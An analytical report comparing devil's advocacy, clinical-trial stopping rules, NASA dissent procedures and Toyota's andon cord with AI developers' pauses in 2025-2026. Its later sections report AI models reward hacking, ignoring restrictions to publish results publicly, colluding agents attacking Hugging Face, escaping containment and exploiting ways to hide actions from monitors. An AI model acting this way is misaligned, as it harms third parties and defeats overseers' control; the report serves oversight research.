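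Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the advocates. Being asked to argue for a view removed the benefit whatever the advocate believed, even when the advocate sincerely held that view and colleagues knew it. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone playing a part, because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

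The scripts are the main strength of this design because they meant that only the dissenter's supposed motive varied. They also make it artificial. Nemeth's advocates could not produce new evidence, whereas a real red team can spend a week building a working attack. She also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether a group avoided a serious mistake.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested people with more experience of organisations: 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members had already chosen the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether the groups looked for information that supported their favourite option or information that might count against it.

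Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information. Confidence explained part of the effect, which fits the idea that people look harder for bad news when they are less sure of themselves. The study had four combinations of conditions, so each had only about 17 groups if the researchers divided them evenly. The researchers also measured what people wanted to read rather than what they decided.

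In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. Groups that initially agreed on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, but those that started with differing views did better, even when no member had first favoured the right candidate. A dissenter can therefore help a group even when wrong, because the argument brings out facts that would otherwise stay with one person.

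The experiments suggest that an appointed critic is better than none, and that a critic who really disagrees is better still, though fewer studies support the second finding. The second finding is a problem for AI developers because the managers whose claim is under review often choose the reviewers, and they have little reason to pick a colleague who already thinks the model is dangerous.

Appointed critics may be more useful when they have more time to prepare. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that requires another memo after it decides to buy a stock. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and must then answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this close to real dissent. Her account describes one firm and is not an experiment, but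 it fits the suspicion that laboratory advocates fail partly because they have nothing at stake and no time to investigate.

Software might avoid some of the problems people have in playing devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people struggle to argue for points they do not believe and may offer only superficial objections. It cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a devil's advocate powered by a language model improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions. Software also has no working relationships to protect. But if Nemeth is right about why role-play fails, colleagues may discount a program's objections for the same reason.

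Requiring dissent does not ensure that people practise it. In 2004 the US Congress required intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed the research and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works. But when he surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts used them more if they had been trained in them or thought them valuable, while time pressure made no detectable difference.

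In a preliminary review of a small sample of publications, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the minority using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. The techniques may have caused this, or careful analysts may be more likely to use them. RAND recommended controlled experiments to find out.

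### How a clinical trial decides to stop

However persuasive a critic is, someone else makes the decision. Researchers running clinical trials often go further and commit in advance, writing down before the first patient enrols what evidence would end the trial early.

In a typical trial, doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the existing one, and results arrive over months or years. If the new treatment is killing people, the trial should stop early. But early results come from few patients and vary widely by chance, so a trial that stops at the first bad month will often stop without good reason.

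Statisticians measure the difference between the groups with a *z* score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If the treatments are equally good, *z* lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time, so a researcher who checks once and uses 1.96 as the limit has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the researcher instead checks five times and stops at the first result beyond the limit, the risk rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent checks would give, because each check includes the patients from the earlier ones.

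The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a remedy in 1979, with limits that are very strict at first and relax as evidence accumulates. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5 ÷ *k*), which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Share of data collected | Risk of a false alarm so far, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien–Fleming limit for *z* | Chance of passing that limit at this look if the treatments are equal |
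|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the first look, only an overwhelming difference stops the trial. This allows a final limit only slightly stricter than the usual 1.96, so the early looks put the researchers at very little disadvantage if the trial runs to its end.

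Some trials use a simpler stopping rule. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* is the protocol for a study of whether patients who have bled into the brain should restart drugs that prevent clots. The trial's monitors work on the principle that halting it may require a difference of at least three standard errors in a major outcome. Because that limit is so high, the number of times the monitors check the data matters little, so the trial needs no fixed schedule of checks. The evidence must also be likely to change how doctors treat future patients.

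These rules all guard against stopping too soon. A rule about harm can reverse the burden of proof. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a trial for patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. The trial is partly meant to test whether adding drug treatment before and after surgery does more harm than good. After the first 80 patients, the trial ends if fewer than half of those given the drugs complete the planned operation, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the comparison group.

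If each group had 40 patients, and 16 of those on the drugs had major complications compared with 8 of the others, the rule would stop the trial. It would do so even though the difference is just under two standard errors, well short of the limit in the RESTART protocol and of O'Brien and Fleming's early limits. The researchers accepted a greater chance of a needless stop to protect patients from a treatment that might be hurting them.

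The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why such rules are worth having. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasoning, reasonably, that irregular heartbeats can kill. The trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. In April 1989 its monitors recommended halting that comparison. The final count, which Echt and colleagues published in 1991, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so researchers who measured only heart rhythm would have judged them a success.

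### Why the sponsor does not see the results

A *data monitoring committee* usually watches the interim results. This is a small board independent of the sponsor, the company or institution running the trial. *Oral versus intravenous antibiotic treatment for bone and joint infections (OVIVA)* describes a typical committee, made up of two specialists in infectious diseases and a senior statistician. None of them recruits, treats or follows up patients in the trial. They meet in private once a year to examine the results by treatment group. The RESTART committee likewise receives its data in strict confidence.

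Keeping early results secret protects a trial from interference by the people running it. If doctors learned that the new treatment seemed to be working better, they might stop offering patients a random choice, or enrol only those they thought would benefit. A company might change the main outcome to one that looked better, or its staff might trade its shares. The damage to the trial would remain even if the early trend proved to be chance.

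Most monitoring boards only advise. In the bowel cancer trial, the steering committee makes the final decision, but it must send the board's reports to the ethics committee and tell that committee whenever it rejects any part of the board's advice. An AI developer could copy this arrangement without giving its sceptics a veto.

How often sponsors follow the advice is hard to establish. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* covers 586 published trials that reported an interim analysis:

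- 444 (76%) continued as planned
- 53 stopped early because of benefit and 22 because of harm, together 13%
- 28 (5%) stopped because they were unlikely to reach a useful answer

These figures show that early stops are a normal part of medical research, though most trials do not end that way. They do not show how many boards recommended a stop and were overruled. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* notes that earlier studies found that boards' work was insufficiently reported. The case for monitoring boards therefore rests more on their design and on individual trials than on any measured rate of compliance with their recommendations.

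Many trials have no data monitoring board. According to *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, 39.7% of nearly 14,000 trials in children reported one, including 60.3% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health and 40.1% of those funded by industry. Trials that ended prematurely were more likely to have had a board than completed trials (45.9% against 37.9%), but this may only mean that researchers appoint boards for riskier trials.

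### Two space shuttles

A critic at a launch may have only an evening to make the case, far less than the months a trial board has between meetings. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight, and they feared that the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. After that launch, they had found the worst leakage past a seal to date.

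NASA managers on the conference call challenged the reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a short private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then approved the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

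The Rogers Commission, which investigated for President Reagan, concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at NASA's urging and against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they were expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. The officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected, because the objection went no further than the people best placed to dismiss it.

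The engineers also failed to present their best evidence. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, including one in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Commission also looked at the flights without damage. Seals had shown heat damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that the 7 damaged flights would include the 4 coldest would be about 1 in 300 (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21). This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because nobody had chosen the comparison in advance. But the figures were available that evening, and nobody on the call had put them in one chart.

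Historians disagree about how much the schedule was to blame. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal, because each safe return seemed to show that the damage was tolerable. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to stay on schedule. If she is right, a limit on seal damage, set before the first flight and hard to change afterwards, might have helped, while more conscientious managers would not have made much difference.

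A similar argument took place over a longer period in 2003. On 16 January, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but programme managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to show that they needed the images, but without them they could not show that the damage was dangerous. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

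The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, although NASA usually demanded proof of safety. It also found that NASA's safety staff depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then need permission from someone who gained nothing from the flight.

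### What NASA does with an objection now

NASA adopted a version of this recommendation. Its engineering, safety and medical officers now have a line of authority separate from that of project managers. Its rules for managing space flight projects also let every team member agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a *formal dissent*.

When someone at NASA raises a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and what each recommends. The matter then goes to the next level of both the project and technical hierarchies. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can take it higher, ultimately to the Administrator. Managers must record the decision and tell the dissenter. The joint statement seems especially useful because it would have forced the people on the Challenger call to separate what they knew about cold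 seals from what they believed.

If a project manager and a technical authority at NASA disagree, the agency prefers to resolve the matter before acting, but the manager may proceed at risk in the meantime after informing the next level up. NASA thus guarantees the dissenter an answer, but not necessarily before the work goes ahead.

Public evidence about how well built-in dissent works comes mainly from individual cases. The best known is the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006. At the readiness review, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained his reasons, including that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal,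 and Discovery returned safely.

One safe return cannot show that Griffin judged the risk correctly, since Challenger had also flown safely nine times before the 1986 disaster. The decision process was better than in 1986 because Griffin heard the objection directly from the people who held it. But both objectors were senior officials, so we can learn little from their case about whether a junior engineer would dare to use the same procedure.

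### A cord that anyone can pull

Stopping the assembly line is routine at Toyota, whereas stopping a shuttle launch is rare and expensive. A cord runs along the line, and any worker who notices a problem is expected to pull it. A light comes on and a team leader hurries over while the line keeps moving. If the leader fixes the problem before the car reaches a marked point, a second pull of the cord cancels the alarm. Otherwise that section of the line stops.

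Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992) reports that the average team member at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls therefore caused little disruption and brought help within seconds, so workers had good reason to pull the cord again.

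In many dangerous industries, companies give workers a similar right, called *stop-work authority*. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had it in April 2010, when a blowout killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. US government investigators concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the disaster. In a survey of workers on the rig a few weeks before the blowout, only about half said they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal. Delays were also expensive, because the rig cost about half a million dollars a day to hire.

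Toyota's workers and the drillers both had permission to stop work. Toyota's workers had constant practice, quick help and little to lose, while a driller who stopped the job would have halted the whole rig and had to justify it. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that a company should count how often its staff use a right to stop, and should worry if they never do.

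### Which of these conditions AI developers lack

Where appointed sceptics and stopping rules worked, the sceptics' pay did not depend on the project going ahead. Drug trial sponsors often pay the members of monitoring boards, but the fee is the same whether the drug succeeds or fails. AI developers' internal sceptics lack this independence, much as NASA's safety staff did when their budget came from the shuttle programme.

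Monitoring boards also see the results themselves, whereas the Columbia engineers could not get the images they needed. AI developers sometimes let internal reviewers see results directly, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, but they still choose what outside reviewers see. A trial would convince few doctors if its sponsor chose what the monitoring board saw.

AI developers mostly lack a duty to answer dissent, though it would be relatively easy to introduce. NASA must give a dissenter a recorded decision, and the bowel cancer investigators must tell an ethics committee when they reject their board's advice. Anthropic does not have to reply to internal criticism of its risk reports, and OpenAI's framework names no outside body that must be told when leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

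OpenAI comes closest to Toyota's practice with Control Room, its system for halting individual research jobs. If staff stop jobs often and restart them easily, they will get the practice that the Deepwater Horizon crew lacked. Delaying a flagship model is more like halting work on the rig, because it happens rarely, costs a great deal, and exposes whoever asks for it to blame if the danger turns out not to be real.

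The comparison with medicine also has limits. Doctors running a trial agree beforehand on an outcome, such as death or stroke, and each new patient adds a little evidence about it. AI developers have no agreed outcome for catastrophic risk, and the substitutes they measure can mislead them as badly as heart rhythm misled doctors in the 1980s. They also have no control group, because nobody can observe the same world with and without a new model. The worst harm might come in a single event, with no gradual rise in casualties as a warning.

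Copying O'Brien and Fleming's limits directly would also be a mistake. Those limits make it hard to stop a trial early because the usual worry is that it will end on a fluke. With a dangerous model, the greater worry is wrongly concluding that it is safe, so the bowel cancer trial, which could be stopped on weaker evidence of harm, is the better precedent.

Repeated testing is a danger for AI developers too, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If a company ran five independent versions of the test and relied on whichever result it liked best, it would have a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.8⁵). Declaring in advance how many tests will be run and which will count, as is the habit in medicine, would prevent this even without an agreed measure of harm.

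Trial methods work better for narrower events that people can count. A developer can tell whether a model in training has reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed, or whether a safety filter has been off for a day. A rule that stops work after one such event needs no *z* score, and an outside monitor could check whether the developer obeyed it.

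## When have developers actually stopped, and what made them stop?

AI developers stopped, delayed or withheld work on at least thirteen occasions in 2025 and 2026. One interruption set training back three days, others lasted weeks, and several ended before the public heard about them. But the two clearest uses of a capability threshold in 2025 did not stop any work.

### Thresholds that caused no pause

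On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy then required them for any model that crossed its threshold for helping people with a basic technical background build weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but it could not rule this out, as it had done for all its earlier models. In one trial described in the model's system card, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet.

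Under ASL-3, Anthropic used filters to block conversations about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. It had prepared both before the launch, so it could start selling Opus 4 immediately.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and added extra safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had set out its preparations for that level the month before, when its models were approaching it. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in hacking ability, also with extra safeguards.

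These thresholds gave both companies a reason to build safeguards before they were sure they would need them. But neither company had to give up a launch, so we can learn little from these cases about what either would have done if the safeguards had been late.

OpenAI delayed another model in July 2025, without citing a threshold. Altman postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, which anyone could download and run, a week before its planned release. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and noted that OpenAI could not recall the weights after releasing them.

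Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν* reports that this was the second delay. Altman had attributed the first to an unexpected and "quite amazing" research result, and in July the head of the project spoke of wanting a model to be proud of in every respect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the wait was for safety and how much for quality. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after the second postponement.

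### Faults in Anthropic's training

Anthropic interrupted its work twice in early 2026 because of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Staff returned to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

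In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. These environments are the tasks, tools and scoring rules it uses to train models. Its teams were creating environments faster than anyone could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained a model on its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use.

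The resumption condition required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could enter another training run, so the burden of proof was on whoever wanted to use it again. Anthropic describes both interruptions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

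The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. The cost was therefore considerable, although Anthropic has not given a figure.

Around the same time, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Months later it was still limiting Claude Mythos 5, which runs without safeguards against hacking, to selected partners, while ordinary customers used models with those safeguards. None of these decisions followed from a pause trigger. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern weapons, sabotage and automated research, and since February the policy had contained no general promise to pause.

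### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, the same model repeatedly ignored its restrictions. In one case, staff told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public code-sharing site.

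OpenAI paused access to the model, although no written trigger covered the problem. The pause came too late to undo the leak. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but others had already used the method in their own work.

Before restoring access, engineers replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. A stricter reviewer might have rated that case as more severe. The model also did not always repeat its earlier actions when replayed, so some of the improvement could have been luck.

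OpenAI disclosed the pause on 20 July, several weeks after it had begun to restore access, and did not say how long the pause lasted. The blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the failures in detail. But he doubted the remedy of better monitoring, because it does not change a model that will get around its instructions to finish a task.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

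In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating during a test, and 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from an independent investigation by METR (2026).

OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also halted RL training on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks. During that time, staff isolated the training systems more strongly, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring.

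OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. The company does not intend to charge customers for the extra computing its new monitoring requires, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The Preparedness Framework did not require the two-week pause. Its rule for halting development depends on how capable a model is. The research model mainly responsible for the attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. The framework did not require training to stop if a model attacked another company.

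A trigger based on smaller events might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place on 11–13 July. An internal service the agents were misusing had failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident its engineers had already studied.

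OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It had halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models from 23 July, and also briefly halted internal ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

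Before restarting external evaluations, Anthropic asked every organisation that runs them to commit to a list of practices. The tests have no internet access by default, and testers check this before each one. They also confirm that the task can be solved, state what the model may and may not touch, and monitor the model live so they can end a test that goes out of bounds. These are the most specific resumption conditions in any of the cases. Several outside organisations have to carry them out, so Anthropic would not be the only one to know if they lapsed. Gizmodo reported that the company had not said when the external pause would end, but Anthropic says in its post that the evaluations have resumed.

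Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It told Axios that the pause was meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

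On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's own pause began in late July and lasted several weeks, it was still under way or only just over at the time. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had stopped certain environments, whereas OpenAI had stopped RL training on its latest models for release. But Anthropic's post twelve days later would have surprised anyone who had read its earlier statement.

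Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release tests had given no warning of such severe misalignment, so a trigger based on those tests would not have caught the problem.

### The restrictions on Astra

OpenAI restricted Astra even though it had not attacked anyone. After several days of strong test results, and on the advice of experts, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced the restrictions the next day. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

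On 18 August, a significant number of the training and evaluation jobs that OpenAI had paused were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was delaying the model but would eventually release it. It also suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public on similar grounds, although that decision concerned release.

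OpenAI's largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra, was also on hold by 18 August. The company gave both the attack on Hugging Face and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It did not say what evidence of alignment had satisfied it.

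Meanwhile, testers were collecting firmer evidence of Astra's abilities. The model scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

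### Did Astra's release meet OpenAI's conditions?

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, at first to a limited set of organisations. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm during development and before release.

The release seems to have formally complied with OpenAI's framework, which leaves it to the company's leadership to judge whether safeguards meet the standard for release. OpenAI stated on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did, in the same announcement as the Critical classification. The rule that development must halt until safeguards are ready therefore had no visible effect of its own.

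OpenAI may have taken the August precautions out of caution, before the rule required them. Or it may have delayed the classification until it could meet the conditions attached to it. The company ran more tests between the two announcements, which supports the first explanation, but nothing it has published rules out the second.

OpenAI's evidence about misuse was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were supposed to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, and OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cyber work.

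OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests. That is a large improvement, but it does not prove that the risk is negligible. A model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests (0.97¹⁰⁰). Astra might also have recognised the tests, which OpenAI had modelled on the July incident.

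OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate work by customer organisations trying to repair weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The strongest reason for doubt is an incident during development. In August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that one failure would not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release began, a research model in training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI has not said that this model was Critical, so the incident does not prove that the company broke its rule, but it suggests that OpenAI was too confident about its training systems when it restarted its largest run.

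### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's monitoring detected the contact within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under the August alert rule, staff should have stopped the run long before they did, but the rule would have required them to pause only that run. OpenAI's managers instead halted training, evaluation and tool use for all the company's most capable models.

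OpenAI also said that before work resumed, it would confirm that its fixes worked and carry out further attacks on its own systems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It would not resume training the affected model and planned to start a new run with better alignment. OpenAI therefore abandoned at least part of its work on that model, although it has not published the cost.

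Teams of AI agents attacking OpenAI's own systems found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how the company had set up its services. Some of these weaknesses let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI fixed them and put two independent barriers between the training systems and the internet. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the stop began.

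OpenAI had not announced what result would count as a pass. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its later statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, which should presumably also worry a developer whose model is rated Critical for hacking.

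In October, two outside reviewers, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

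In November the company said that requiring safety cases throughout training would slow releases but make it more confident about proceeding, according to IT之家.

### Two more releases held back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In its explanation, Meta did not say what its testers had found or whether its framework required the delay.

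On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented Astra's adherence to such limits as one of the model's main improvements. OpenAI released another model of the new generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

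This is one of the few cases in which a company's own tests prevented a release without an outside incident involving the same model. The Preparedness Framework may have contributed, since it prohibited selling a model as capable as Astra without sufficient safeguards. But no published decision shows that a rule forced OpenAI's managers to withhold the model.

### Rules or managers' choices?

Managers chose nearly all of these stops. Only the restrictions on Astra clearly began with a threshold the company had written down in advance, although the same threshold helped delay OpenAI's largest run.

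Only six of the thirteen stops followed incidents, counting the largest run, which had more than one cause. Anthropic's two interruptions in early 2026 followed faults in training, and it withheld Mythos because of the model's capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results did not satisfy its developer. Managers sometimes acted before anyone outside the company had been harmed, even when no rule required it.

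The case for written rules depends mainly on Astra. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the current High and Critical levels almost 16 months before the company applied the Critical level to a model. The managers who saw Astra's results therefore could not decide what counted as alarming without openly changing the policy. They acted within a day, although the model had harmed nobody. Without a threshold, they might have treated a perfect score in a hacking test mainly as a selling point.

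But OpenAI reached its conclusion less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, when it was already tightening security and had good reason to be careful. It is impossible to know whether it would have done as much without the attack. The framework also did not specify which work should stop while the evidence was inconclusive. Probably the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act, and the July attack made it act more firmly.

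Managers' freedom to choose when to stop also had advantages. It let them respond to the long-running model's failures, which no rule covered, and make the September stop much broader than the alert rule required. OpenAI has since promised "pacing capabilities when needed", which preserves that freedom. But the same managers also decide when the need has passed. They generally resumed work once engineers had finished a set of repairs, without first publishing a risk threshold they had to get below.

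Outsiders can check only some of this. They have documented two of the incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the actions of Claude Mythos 5 in the British test. Anyone can also see that a company has not released a model. But the companies are the only source for whether they paused training, what the pauses covered, how long they lasted and why they happened. Altman announced the delay of the open-weight model himself, but the companies rarely identify who made these decisions.

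OpenAI now lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident. If colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This could make the public record more complete, though people inside the company still make the final decision.

| Case | Evidence | Did a written rule apply? | What stopped, and what continued | How long | What allowed a restart | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
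| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Yes, it required stronger safeguards | Nothing stopped | No pause | Not needed | Filters and extra security |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might be High in biology | Yes, it required stronger safeguards | Nothing stopped | No pause | Not needed | Extra safeguards |
| OpenAI: open-weight model, July 2025 | Not disclosed | None cited | Release stopped; testing continued | Under four weeks | More safety tests | A second delay |
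| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training, February 2026 | Reward hacking | No | Staff discarded recent training, then continued | Three days of training lost | Changed training tasks | Three days of training |
| Anthropic: RL environments, April 2026 | Flawed tasks and scoring | No | Changes to environments stopped; repairs continued | About a month | Repair and a new review | Staff time |
| Anthropic: Mythos release, April 2026 | Cybersecurity concerns | No | Public release stopped; limited access continued | No end date given | None announced | Not disclosed |
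| OpenAI: long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Unauthorised actions | No | Internal access stopped | Not disclosed | New tests, training and monitoring | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: research runs and RL training, after the July 2026 attack | Attack on Hugging Face | No | Tool use and some RL training stopped; limited work resumed first | Two weeks for RL training | Stronger isolation and monitoring | "Great cost and delays" |
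| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, from 23 July 2026 | Unauthorised access to real systems | No | External tests stopped; internal tests paused briefly | Over by 31 August | New practices for testers | Delayed tests |
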